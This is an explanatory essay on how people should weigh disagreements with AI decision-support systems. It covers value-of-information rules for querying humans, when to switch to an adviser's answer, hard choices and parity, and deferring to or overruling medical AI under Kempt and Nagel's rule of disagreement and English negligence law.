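If a person has time to examine only some disagreements, the smaller ones may be more useful than the larger ones, because a large disagreement can be entirely predictable. Suppose a system always rates the clarity of a scientific paper two points higher than human reviewers do. Subtracting two points gives a reviewer's score, so nobody needs to ask for it. Now suppose the system gives every paper a 6 for originality, while reviewers' scores are spread evenly from 3 to 9. The average gap is smaller, about 1.7 points, but the only way to learn a reviewer's score for a particular paper is to ask.

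Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, turn this into a rule. When judgments combine in a simple linear way, the value of asking a person about one aspect of a decision is

$$\beta^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(H_{\perp})$$

$H_{\perp}$ is the part of the person's judgment that the system's output can't predict, $\mathrm{Var}$ measures how much that part varies from case to case, and $\beta$ measures how strongly it affects the outcome. Asking the person is therefore worthwhile when their answer is hard to predict and relevant to the outcome.

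They tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects to predict the reviewers' average score on a scale of 1 to 10. Predictions based only on the assessments of one language model, GPT-5-mini, were off by about 0.7 points, and those based on human judgments of all ten aspects were off by just under 0.5. Human judgments of only three well-chosen aspects gave about the same accuracy as judgments of all ten. Choosing two aspects by the largest expected disagreement instead of by the rule increased the error by 0.08 to 0.14 points, a large difference given that human judgments of all ten aspects reduce the error by only about 0.2.

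The researchers used a language model to extract judgments from existing reviews and did not ask reviewers any questions, so the results show which information predicts a score but not whether decisions would improve. The rule also selected the same three aspects for every paper (whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is and how significant it is), so a fixed list of those aspects would have worked just as well.

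The rule, which looks for frequent variation, never chose ethics because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it and the extracted judgments hardly varied. Such a rule can therefore miss rare but serious problems. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that a person will always assess such matters, even when the system's output suggests no disagreement.

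## When the person's own reasons are inconclusive

How seriously a person should take a disagreement depends partly on how sure she was of her own answer. Advice seems most likely to help someone who found it hard to choose between the options. But a choice can be hard for different reasons, and the reason affects what she can learn from a contrary recommendation.

A person's reasons are sometimes inconclusive because evidence is missing. Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram without the patient's earlier scans, so she can't tell whether a small mass is new. She leans towards no recall, but a system that has analysed the earlier scans recommends recall. The recommendation may reflect the facts she lacks, and it gives her a reason to find the scans.

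Sometimes a doctor has all the evidence about a mass, but it is evenly balanced. The mass has smooth edges, which suggests that it is harmless, but it has grown, which suggests that it isn't. The decision support system has no facts that she lacks. But if it was trained on thousands of masses with known outcomes, a contrary recommendation may show that she gives one of the two signs too little weight.

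Sometimes more evidence wouldn't help. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives the example of someone choosing between careers in accounting and music. Accounting offers more financial security and music more artistic pleasure. Even if she knows exactly what each life would be like, she may find neither better overall, yet not think them equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". If that description is correct, a contrary recommendation can't show that she has chosen wrongly, though it can reveal how the system weighs money against pleasure. The recommendation may also include something she had overlooked, but in that case she was missing evidence.

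Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes choices that have a right answer, even if nobody knows it, from choices that may not have one. Whether a treatment will help a patient has a right answer, but how to share out scarce medical resources in a pandemic may not. The difference matters because an adviser can be accurate only when a right answer exists.

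### When to switch

Take a choice between two options, one of them right, where both possible mistakes are equally bad. The radiologist is right with probability $p$, which is at least 0.5, and she knows this. An adviser is right with probability $q$, and its errors are independent of hers. If it contradicts her, either she is right and the adviser is wrong, which has probability $p(1-q)$, or the reverse, which has probability $(1-p)q$. She should switch if the reverse is more likely:

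$$(1-p)\,q > p\,(1-q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > p$$

She should always keep her own answer if $q \le p$ and always use the adviser's if $q > p$. She will then be right with probability $\max(p,\,q)$, compared with $p$ without the advice, so the advice is worth $\max(0,\,q-p)$. The general formula for the value of information gives the same result in this case.

With an adviser that is right 70% of the time, the results for an undecided and a confident radiologist are as follows.

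| Per 100 cases | Undecided ($p=0.5$) | Confident ($p=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser contradicts her | 50 | 34 |
| of which she is right | 15 | 27 |
| of which the adviser is right | 35 | 7 |
| Chance her own answer is right after contrary advice | 30% | 79% |
| Best response | switch | stay |
| Value of the advice | 0.2 | 0 |

The confident radiologist should reject all 34 contrary recommendations. Each one lowers her confidence from 90% to 79%, which might justify another test but not a different answer. The undecided radiologist, whose own answer is no better than a coin toss, should follow the adviser's recommendation whether or not it matches her own.

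Now suppose one radiologist is undecided about half of her cases and 90% sure about the rest. She is right 70% of the time overall, the same as the adviser, but the adviser can still help her. If she follows it when she is undecided and ignores it when she is sure, she will be right in 70% of the first half and 90% of the second, or 80% overall. A comparison of averages would not show this gain. She achieves complementarity without having to judge any advice, as did the user in Lehner and colleagues' paper who knew her own limits.

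### Where the rule goes wrong

The gain in that example depends entirely on how well her confidence matches her accuracy. If she is right 80% of the time when she feels sure and 60% when she doesn't, the same policy is right 75% of the time. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, the policy is right 70% of the time, no better than always following the adviser or always ignoring it.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can both reduce accuracy. A radiologist who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time will reject an adviser that is right 70% of the time, and get ten fewer cases right in every 100. A radiologist who feels 60% sure but is right 80% of the time will follow the same adviser, and also get ten fewer cases right in every 100.

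$q$ has to be the adviser's accuracy in cases like the one at hand. Its overall accuracy can be used when errors are independent, but may be misleading when they are shared. The system described earlier only repeats a laboratory test, which is right 70% of the time, to a physician whose own examination is right 80% of the time. When the two conflict, she should be about 63% sure of her examination. If $q$ is the system's overall accuracy of 70%, the rule seems to favor switching. But in these conflicts the system is right only 37% of the time, so she should stick with her examination.

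If $q$ is measured on the right cases, the rule holds however the person's and the adviser's errors are related, because always following the adviser rather than one's own judgment changes accuracy by exactly $q-p$. The rule is hard to apply because cases a person finds difficult are often difficult for the system too. A system that is right 85% of the time on clear mammograms might be right only 55% of the time on blurred ones. A radiologist who is 60% sure about a blurred one should then keep her answer.

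Unequal costs change the point at which the decision should flip. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the usual threshold. In medical terms, if $c_I$ is the cost of treating a healthy patient and $c_{II}$ the cost of missing an ill one, a physician should treat when

$$P(\text{ill}) > \frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}}$$

Suppose missing an illness is five times as bad as treating someone needlessly. A physician should then treat a patient if the probability of illness is above one in six, or about 17%. If she is 90% sure that the patient is healthy, she should not treat. But if an independent adviser that is right 70% of the time reports that the patient is ill, the probability of illness rises from 10% to 21%, and she should treat even though she still thinks the patient is probably healthy.

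McLaughlin and Spiess are mainly interested in a problem that the recommendation itself creates. A doctor may fear that she will be blamed more for a mistake if she made it against the system's advice. In the example, if missing an illness feels nine times as bad as needless treatment once the system has recommended treatment, her threshold falls from 17% to 10%. She will then treat some patients whom she would have been right not to treat. They suggest that the system make no recommendation when it is least certain. This loses some information, but it leaves the doctor free to use her own.

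### Advice for the cases people are unsure about

If advice helps most where people are unsure, designers could build systems for those cases and let people handle the rest. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this with an invented hiring task. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. Participants could see which role an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, which the algorithm used instead of the role. Someone who used either piece of information perfectly, alone, would be right 76% of the time.

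All engineering applicants were good, so participants could be certain about them. They could be much less certain about the others, since 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good.

One version of the algorithm, called "Predictive", recommended hiring applicants of a given personality type if at least half of them were good. This is the best rule for an algorithm that decides alone. Another version, called "Complementary", left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them whatever it recommended. The two versions gave different recommendations for only one personality type. Most of the good applicants of that type were engineers, so "Predictive" recommended hiring applicants of that type and "Complementary" didn't.

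Two other versions made no recommendation for some personality types, so participants had to rely on what they knew about the role. About 240 people used each version, and about 120 worked without one.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Triage (Predictive, but sometimes silent) | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary Triage (Complementary, but sometimes silent) | 80.1% |
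| Algorithm alone, at its best | 76.0% |

People with the "Predictive" version did no better than the algorithm would have done alone. People with any of the other three versions did better than both the algorithm and people without help. Those with "Complementary" did best, though their lead over people with the version that was sometimes silent could be due to chance. If people had always followed the advice from "Complementary", they would have done no better than with "Predictive", because it advised against hiring some good engineers. It helped because participants often overrode its advice about engineers and followed it about the other candidates.

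Participants without recommendations also show how people can waste weak evidence. They seem to have hired applicants roughly in proportion to how many were good, which was about 60% for sales roles. Hiring 60% at random gives 52% correct decisions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while hiring everyone would have given 60%. An adviser can therefore help an unsure person partly by giving her a recommendation to follow consistently.

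The experiment was simpler than real work. Participants had a chart showing how role and personality type related to quality, and the designers knew exactly which cases people would be sure about. A hospital would have to learn this from records, and doctors are sometimes certain with less justification than participants had about these engineers. Even so, about 35% of those who began the task failed a question about the rules and could not continue, and 376 of the 961 who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The advantage of the complementary designs was clearer among those who had understood.

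### What people do when they are unsure

In McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment, the role determined who should be unsure, and nobody asked participants how confident they felt. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, come closer to a direct test. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI systems as teammates. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

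The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. In 50.7% of cases, the team had no first answer or wasn't confident in the one it had. Teams then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. If few of the uncertain first answers were right, most of the improvement must have come from these cases.

By the rule above, deferring was sensible if an unsure team's own chance of being right was below 73%. But the figures combine teams that had a tentative answer with teams that had none, and the system can't disagree with a team that has no answer. The question writers had also tried to write questions that people and AI would need each other to answer. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than current ones, so a team today might have reason to defer more often.

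When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two systems gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this, apparently because they trusted their first answers too much.

In these tournaments, a system's confidence score was not a reliable guide to the rule's $q$, the system's likely accuracy in the case at hand, though in principle it could be. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was little better than chance, and teams that relied on the scores to revise an answer were right 52.3% of the time. Teams had to learn from experience which system to believe. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

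Doctors also describe turning to a system when they are undecided. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Most had used AI tools at work or in research. Experienced clinicians typically made up their own minds, then used the tool as a check. In the few cases where they remained unsure, they wanted a real second opinion. One dermatologist admitted looking at the tool's output quite often when "vacillating".

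Some clinicians would cut out a suspicious mole whatever the tool recommended. This can be justified because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. Suppose it is 50 times as bad, so removal makes sense whenever the chance of melanoma is above about 2%. A dermatologist puts the chance at 20%, and an independent tool that is right 90% of the time classifies the mole as harmless. The chance of melanoma falls to 2.7%, and she should still remove it. Other clinicians hoped that a second opinion would spare patients unnecessary removals. That would require a more accurate tool or a less suspicious mole.

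Interviews show what clinicians believe they do, and the researchers recruited many of these clinicians through professional contacts. But Partridge and colleagues also cite experimental findings that fit what the clinicians said. Confident, experienced clinicians largely ignored the system, while inexperienced ones were more likely to accept advice that contradicted their own judgment, which put them at risk when the system was poor.

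There is therefore fairly little evidence on how the results vary with people's initial confidence. A better test would record each person's answer, and the probability they give it, before they see any advice. It would then report how often sure and unsure people each followed good and bad contrary advice. This would show whether unsure people gain only because they defer more (response bias) or also because they are better at telling good advice from bad (discrimination).

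### The argument for parity

None of this applies to options on a par, because no $p$ or $q$ exists if there is no right answer. Whether such options exist is disputed. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues for them with a choice of dessert in which all that matters is which tastes better to you now:

1. Apple pie tastes neither better nor worse to you than lemon sorbet.
2. Apple pie with whipped cream tastes better than apple pie without it.
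3. Apple pie with whipped cream does not taste better than lemon sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet tasted equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. By steps 2 and 3, this is false, so they don't taste equally good.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

Kozlovski applies what philosophers call the small-improvement argument to careers. An extra $500 a year improves the accounting job but needn't make it better than the musician's job, so the two jobs weren't equally good to begin with.

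The argument rules out one option being better than the other, worse than it or equally good, but it doesn't show how the two are related. Chang proposes that they are on a par. The pie and the sorbet are similarly tasty but very different in kind, so the difference between them has a size, unlike the difference between two equal things, but doesn't favour either.

A rival explanation is that one career may be better and the person doesn't know which. The small-improvement argument can't rule this out by itself, because someone who doesn't know which job is better may not know whether $500 makes the difference either. Chang therefore starts with taste, on which a person is the authority. For careers, she argues that people can be sure enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, just as they can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights.

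The argument seems weakest where it moves from desserts to careers. A person knows how a pie tastes to her now, but she knows much less about how she would feel after ten years of accounting. Some philosophers therefore hold that all hard choices are hard because of ignorance, though *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes this as a minority view.

Another rival view, held by Joseph Raz, is that the options can't be compared at all. Raz thinks it can still be rational to choose a pear over a banana because you want the pear. Chang replies that if wanting the pear is relevant, it should have counted from the start and made the pear the better option, so bringing it in afterwards counts it twice. She also thinks that people choosing careers or places to live are exercising reason, which they couldn't be if the options were incomparable.

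A third possibility is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that accounting is the better career. Chang objects that anyone could then settle the matter by sharpening the word as they liked, and that tossing a coin would be fine. For a career, that seems wrong to her, and not just because so much depends on it. Wang disagrees about smaller choices, since a traveller who finds neither Lisbon nor Barcelona better, and doesn't find them equal, can surely just pick one. If so, the objection to coin tossing may come from the stakes, or from a suspicion that more thought would reveal something relevant, which weakens the case against vagueness.

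### Handing hard choices to people

Chang wants people involved because she thinks that when options are on a par, and the reasons the world provides don't favour either, a person can create a new reason by committing to something. Someone who commits to artistic pleasure, and not merely because she feels like it, gives herself more reason to be a musician. Someone else could commit to financial security and so have more reason to be an accountant. Or they could "drift" into either career, for instance because it is easiest or would please their parents. Chang doesn't consider drifting irrational, but she thinks a person who drifts doesn't stand behind the choice.

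Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that machines that make choices for people should recognise hard choices and wait for human input. She accepts that such machines will spread. In an interview reported in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she objects that current systems assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and so force a solution that people may not want. Under her alternative, as described in The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), the machine would defer to a person, who either commits or drifts. A commitment would influence the machine's later decisions in similar cases, but drifting would not.

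That last feature fits awkwardly with her account of commitment. In *Hard Choices*, commitments don't bind people in the future, and they can abandon one a moment after making it. A machine that treated last year's commitment as settled might keep choosing for a person on the basis of a commitment they no longer hold.

For a decision support system, deferring to the person would mean presenting the options without recommending one. The system would first have to detect that the options are on a par, and Wang explains why ordinary designs can't. Many multiply each consideration by a weight and add up the results, so they always rate one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. Others list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. But such a list might include both a policy that saves a thousand lives and one that saves none but costs slightly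 less, even though the choice between them is easy.

Wang suggests using several sets of weights, each representing a reasonable way to balance the considerations. If the same option scores highest under every set, the system recommends it. If the highest-scoring option depends on the set, the choice is hard. Suppose accounting scores 9 for security and 3 for pleasure, and music scores 3 and 9. Accounting scores higher overall when security has more weight, and music does when pleasure has more weight, so the choice is hard if both weightings are reasonable.

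| Weight on security | Accounting | Music | Accounting after a small raise (security 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The different weights give conflicting results both before and after the raise, as the small-improvement argument requires. A system with only the 50% weight would rate the jobs equal at first and recommend accounting after the raise. But someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the designers allowed only weights from 55% to 60%, the system would recommend accounting every time and the choice would no longer look hard. The same calculation could represent uncertainty about a single correct set of weights, so conflicting results don't prove that the options are on a par.

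Wang also doubts that handing over every hard choice is practical. Self-driving cars constantly trade one person's risk against another's convenience, and stopping to ask would be dangerous. Decisions about liver transplants allow more time. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, removed any rule that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and let policymakers choose among the rest.

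### Can disagreement help when no answer is correct?

If two careers are on a par, advice that moves someone from one to the other doesn't give her a better career. Advice that can't change a decision has none of the value that decision theory measures, and here even advice that changes the decision could have none.

A contrary recommendation might also lead her to discover that the choice wasn't hard after all, because she had overlooked a fact or a third option, such as a part-time accounting job that leaves her evenings free for music. Or it might make her notice that she was about to become an accountant only because her parents expected it. She could then still commit to accounting, but for reasons of her own. That would be an improvement only if committing is better than drifting, which doesn't follow from Chang's claim that both are rational.

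Kozlovski objects that there is no expertise for the person to rely on. He compares people facing ordinary decisions to detectives looking for an answer, and people facing hard choices to authors deciding what happens next. Letting a system choose would not improve the decision, and would take away some of their power to shape who they are. This objection applies to delegation, and someone who only hears a recommendation can still refuse it. But she has no decisive reason to refuse. If going against the system also brings a little extra blame or effort, she may end up following whatever it recommends. The system could then have the most influence where it has the least to offer, and if thousands of people consulted it, many of them would be swayed in the same direction.

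Some people may welcome having a machine settle a choice when their own reasons are inconclusive. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it can be an advantage that nobody is fully responsible for what autonomous machines decide. When every option involves a serious moral loss, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a person a burden she has no good way to carry. For a trivial choice, such as one between two holidays, a recommendation could save time, as tossing a coin would.

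If Chang is wrong and hard choices are hard only because of ignorance, the rule comparing $p$ with $q$ applies to careers too. A system that had followed thousands of similar people might then predict better than the person herself which job would suit her, and its disagreement would be valuable evidence. She usually can't tell whether her evidence is balanced or the options are on a par, since the two feel much the same. As a test, Goodman suggests asking whether the choice would still be hard if she knew everything relevant to it.

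The grounds for a recommendation can help her answer that question. If she is advised to choose accounting because the orchestra is about to close, she learns something about the world that she can check. But if the reason is that security counts for 60% of the score, she learns only what weight someone else picked, and she is free to pick another.

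## Who should give way when a disagreement stays unresolved

Many medical systems give a recommendation and a confidence score but no reasons that a doctor could check. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who uses such a system and thinks a tumour may be malignant. The system, which diagnoses malignancy more accurately than he does, classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He follows the system and doesn't recommend a biopsy, perhaps because he has disagreed with it before and been wrong. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies after the delay in treatment.

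The radiologist can't tell whether the system detected something he missed or made a mistake. If the patient's family asks why he changed his mind, he can only point to the system's record. If he had stood by his own view, he couldn't have explained where the system went wrong. Medical ethicists disagree about what a doctor in his position should do.

### Can a system be a peer?

Philosophers have a similar debate about disagreements between people. In a standard example, two friends each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have the same information and are equally good at arithmetic, which makes them "epistemic peers". On the "equal weight" view, each should think the other's answer is as likely to be right as her own. On the "steadfast" view, a friend who has calculated correctly may stand by her answer, because the numbers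 support it whatever the other friend thinks.

Probability supports the equal weight view if each friend knows only how reliable they both are. When two independent sources conflict, the more reliable one is more likely to be right, by the rule for when to switch. The friends are equally reliable, so if one of their answers is right, each answer has a 50% chance of being the right one, even if both friends are normally right 95% of the time. A steadfast friend may reply that she also knows her own reasoning, but people who have made a mistake usually find their reasoning convincing too.

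In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) apply the equal weight view to doctors. When a colleague disagrees, a doctor should become less confident, and the two can then settle the matter by exchanging reasons. They argue that a decision support system can't be a peer because it neither gives such reasons nor responds to them. They accept that software comes close to giving reasons when it shows which features of a case most influenced its output, but object that the doctor has to interpret those features herself and will bring her own assumptions to them.

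Their argument relies on a demanding idea of a peer as someone who can take part in a discussion. A pregnancy test can't do that, yet a doctor who expected a negative result should change her mind when a reliable test is positive. Likewise, she should take a system's answer into account even if the system can't discuss it. But because she can't ask whether this is one of the cases in which the system fails, she has to rely on its track record.

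Human second opinions may also involve less reasoning than this contrast suggests. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that many are informal and hard to distinguish from a quick consultation. Lang and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex London's point that a clinician's overall impression of a patient is often not very transparent either. Clinicians also disagree about how a system ranks against their colleagues. Among those who spoke to Partridge and colleagues about detecting melanoma, some compared its second opinion to that of a more expert colleague, others to that of a peer or a less expert colleague.

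### Deferring and overruling

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, sort the proposals for handling such cases into three: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another doctor. The argument for deferring goes roughly as follows:

1. A doctor should believe whatever her evidence makes most likely.
2. The system is right more often than she is in cases like this one.
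3. She has no other evidence about which of them is mistaken.
4. So she should adopt the system's answer.

Pozzi and colleagues find versions of this view in two earlier papers. Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who meets her obligations as a reasoner will align her verdict with a superior system's, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care. Grote and Berens discuss a dermatologist who disagrees with an algorithm when both are similarly confident. They think it is reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

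Good average performance isn't enough to support the second premise. Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a system can outperform the average doctor without outperforming this doctor on this patient. Pozzi and colleagues add that researchers often exaggerate how well medical systems perform in practice. However, Berz also cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic case descriptions, in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did better still.

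The third premise is often false, because a doctor who has examined a patient usually has information that the system lacks. Pozzi and colleagues therefore object to treating the system as an "epistemic authority", a source whose answer replaces the rest of one's evidence. A doctor can give the system's answer great weight and still combine it with what she has seen.

Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion is about what to believe, which may not determine the treatment. The radiologist could have deferred to the system about the diagnosis and still ordered the biopsy, just as a dermatologist should remove the suspicious mole even though it is probably harmless.

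The case for letting the decision maker overrule the system starts from responsibility. A doctor answers for her decision, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for something she couldn't control, so she must be able to reject the system's advice. Guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association supports this power, as does Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

This argument establishes who has the final say, but not how to use it. A doctor who overruled the system in every disagreement would get no more from it than from an adviser who always agreed with her, since its advice would never change her decision. Pozzi and colleagues accept that the guidelines don't require this, but complain that the guidelines don't specify when overruling is appropriate. As a warning, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, which seriously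 injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. One accident outside medicine can't show how often overrides do harm, but it does show that overriding a system isn't always the cautious option.

Future doctors seem to favour the physician's judgment. In October 2019, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues asked new medical students at two Munich universities what should happen if a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm differed about a treatment (*German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 2022). Of the 833 who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. In a separate item, 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose. Students rated each statement independently, so they could agree with more than one.

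The survey is seven years old, and the students were in their first days of medical school. About two thirds of them didn't feel well informed about AI in medicine. The question also gave no accuracy for the physician, so the answers can't show whether students would back a physician they knew to be less accurate than the algorithm.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel want to use accurate systems without leaving a doctor alone with a disagreement she can't resolve. Under their "rule of disagreement", the physician in charge first makes her own diagnosis, and the system then makes one independently. If the system confirms hers, she can go ahead. If it contradicts hers, the conflict counts as a disagreement "requiring a second opinion of another physician". Their argument has four steps:

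1. A doctor who rejects a second opinion owes a justification for doing so.
2. If the second opinion comes from a colleague, the two can exchange reasons until she has one.
3. If it comes from a system, they can't.
4. So when a system contradicts her, she should turn to another doctor, with whom she can.

Kempt and Nagel treat agreement differently because they think it does not create the obligation that disagreement does. A doctor whose diagnosis has been confirmed has no reason to suppose she is mistaken, so the system can replace a colleague who would only have confirmed it. They add that the system's confidence should be sufficiently high.

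Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't let the doctor simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right about responsibility, but a sensible doctor would still become less sure of her own diagnosis and might order another test. The analogy shows why she can't pass the decision to a system, but not that she should discount the system's answer.

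It is also unclear how much power the rule gives the second doctor. In Kempt and Nagel's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short summary of the proposal, the second doctor is meant to "break the tie", but the paper itself leaves the final diagnosis to the physician in charge. A second doctor who sides with the system at least gives the physician someone to argue with. But if the two doctors agree, they outvote the system without knowing why it disagreed. They may both be making the same mistake, just as the tie-breakers in the studies by Berger and colleagues often made the same mistake as the system.

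Whether the rule saves work depends on what it replaces. In the table of 100 mammograms, the radiologist and the system disagree about 30. A clinic where two radiologists read every mammogram would need a second reading for 30 of them instead of all 100. In a clinic where radiologists ask a colleague about only five difficult cases in 100, the rule would increase second readings from five to 30.

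The rule also gives a busy doctor a reason to avoid disagreeing. Kempt and Nagel foresee that she might look at the system's diagnosis first and then find a way to justify the same one. Such cases would count as confirmed without an independent check. They suggest building systems that respond only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, and also appealing to professional ethics. Where no doctor is available, they accept that people may have to use a system without the rule, because the need for care outweighs the worry about responsibility.

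Lang and colleagues propose another way to deal with that worry, in which clinicians, hospitals and developers voluntarily share some responsibility for a system's errors, including errors for which none of them is strictly to blame. If that worked, a second doctor would no longer be needed just to ensure that someone answers for the decision, though a second opinion might still improve it.

### Does agreement need a justification too?

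Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that a doctor who relies on a matching second opinion has to justify treating it as confirmation, because two parties can reach the same answer by coincidence or for different reasons. Suppose a doctor diagnoses cancer from the ragged edge of a mass, and a system makes the same diagnosis because of a mark left by one hospital's scanner. The system's answer does nothing to support hers. If the system is opaque, she can't tell such a match from real confirmation.

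Jongsma and Sand conclude that if a doctor must consult another doctor when the system disagrees, they must also do so when it agrees. Every case would then need a second human opinion, so the system would add work instead of saving it. They see this as a possible reason to reject the rule of disagreement.

Agreement can be mistaken, but it doesn't follow that it deserves as much scrutiny as disagreement. In the mammogram table, the radiologist is wrong in 10 of the 70 cases where the system agrees with her and in 20 of the 30 where it doesn't. A colleague is therefore much more likely to find a mistake by reviewing the disagreements. A doctor can also justify an agreed diagnosis as she would have before the system existed, by giving her own reasons for it.

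The table also shows that the system made the same mistake as the radiologist in ten of the radiologist's 30 errors, so under the rule nobody would look at those cases again. Pozzi and colleagues cite other researchers who call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's belief in a wrong answer. A clinic could send a random tenth of the cases in which the two agree to a second radiologist. In this example, that would add seven readings to the 30 the rule already requires. The extra readings would catch at most one of the ten shared errors on average, but over time they would show how common such errors are and whether doctors are right to trust agreement as much as they do.

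Jongsma and Sand would rather make systems easier to interpret and train doctors to monitor them, for example by checking whether the systems' accuracy is declining. The benefit of easier interpretation needs testing, since written rationales didn't improve decisions in the study by Lane and colleagues.

### Asking what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues think supporters of all three positions are too quick to decide who should give way. They describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers close monitoring without treatment. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter, because very small clots may not always need treatment and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding.

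The system and Dr Parker may disagree because they have different evidence. The system may have relied mainly on the scan, while Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. They may also weigh the same evidence differently, such as the earlier bleeding. Or they may differ over values. Both recommendations are cautious, but the system's guards against another clot and Dr Parker's guards against a bleed.

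The right response depends on the source of the disagreement. If evidence is missing, Dr Parker can look for it or repeat a test. If the two weigh the same evidence differently, data on similar patients may help. If they differ over which harm is worse, greater accuracy won't resolve the disagreement. When the options are on a par, there may be no right answer.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of the three general policies works well in this case. Deferring to the system would ignore what the patient told Dr Parker, and simply overruling it would discard whatever it had found. Waiting for a second doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might recommend a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug. They suggest that Dr Parker might take the system's output seriously and settle on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding.

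A compromise isn't always safer, though. A weaker treatment could fail to control a dangerous clot and still cause a bleed, which would make it worse than either original proposal. A compromise makes sense if it is a good option in its own right, not merely because it lies between two others.

The larger difficulty is that Dr Parker may not be able to tell what she and an opaque system disagree about. She can partly find out by checking which data the system received. If it never had the patient's history of bleeding, she and the system used different evidence. If it did, she could rerun it without that history and see whether the recommendation changes. But Kempt and Nagel warn against letting doctors adjust how a system interprets its data, because they might keep adjusting it until it agreed with them. Rerunning the system is useful only if she doesn't treat the altered result as a new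 opinion.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement, and they leave detailed criteria to future work. They criticize the guidelines on overruling for leaving the doctor to decide what is appropriate, but their own position does the same. A hospital still needs a default for a doctor who has ten minutes and can't identify the source of the conflict. Berz suggests automatically sending cases to a human reviewer when the stakes are high or the system reports low confidence.

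Patients could also have a say. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about such disagreements and how much weight the patients' preferences should have. Berz doubts that patients can decide between a doctor and a system when they can't assess either. That is a good objection if the doctor and the system disagree about what a scan shows, but it has less force if they agree about the clot and differ over which risk to take, because the patient may have a clear view on whether a clot or a bleed would be worse.

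### How liability can tilt the decision

A doctor also has to consider what will happen to her if she is wrong. Berz examines this under English negligence law, where a court generally asks whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. That opinion must also be logically defensible. A doctor isn't negligent merely because she rejected advice that turned out to be right, or because the system was more accurate on average.

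In Berz's view, a doctor can have a duty to follow a system's advice only if using the system is lawful and suitable for the patient and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service, has endorsed it. She must also be able to understand in clinical terms why the system made the recommendation. Even then, she may reject the advice, but she should have a reason based on the patient or on a known limitation of the system.

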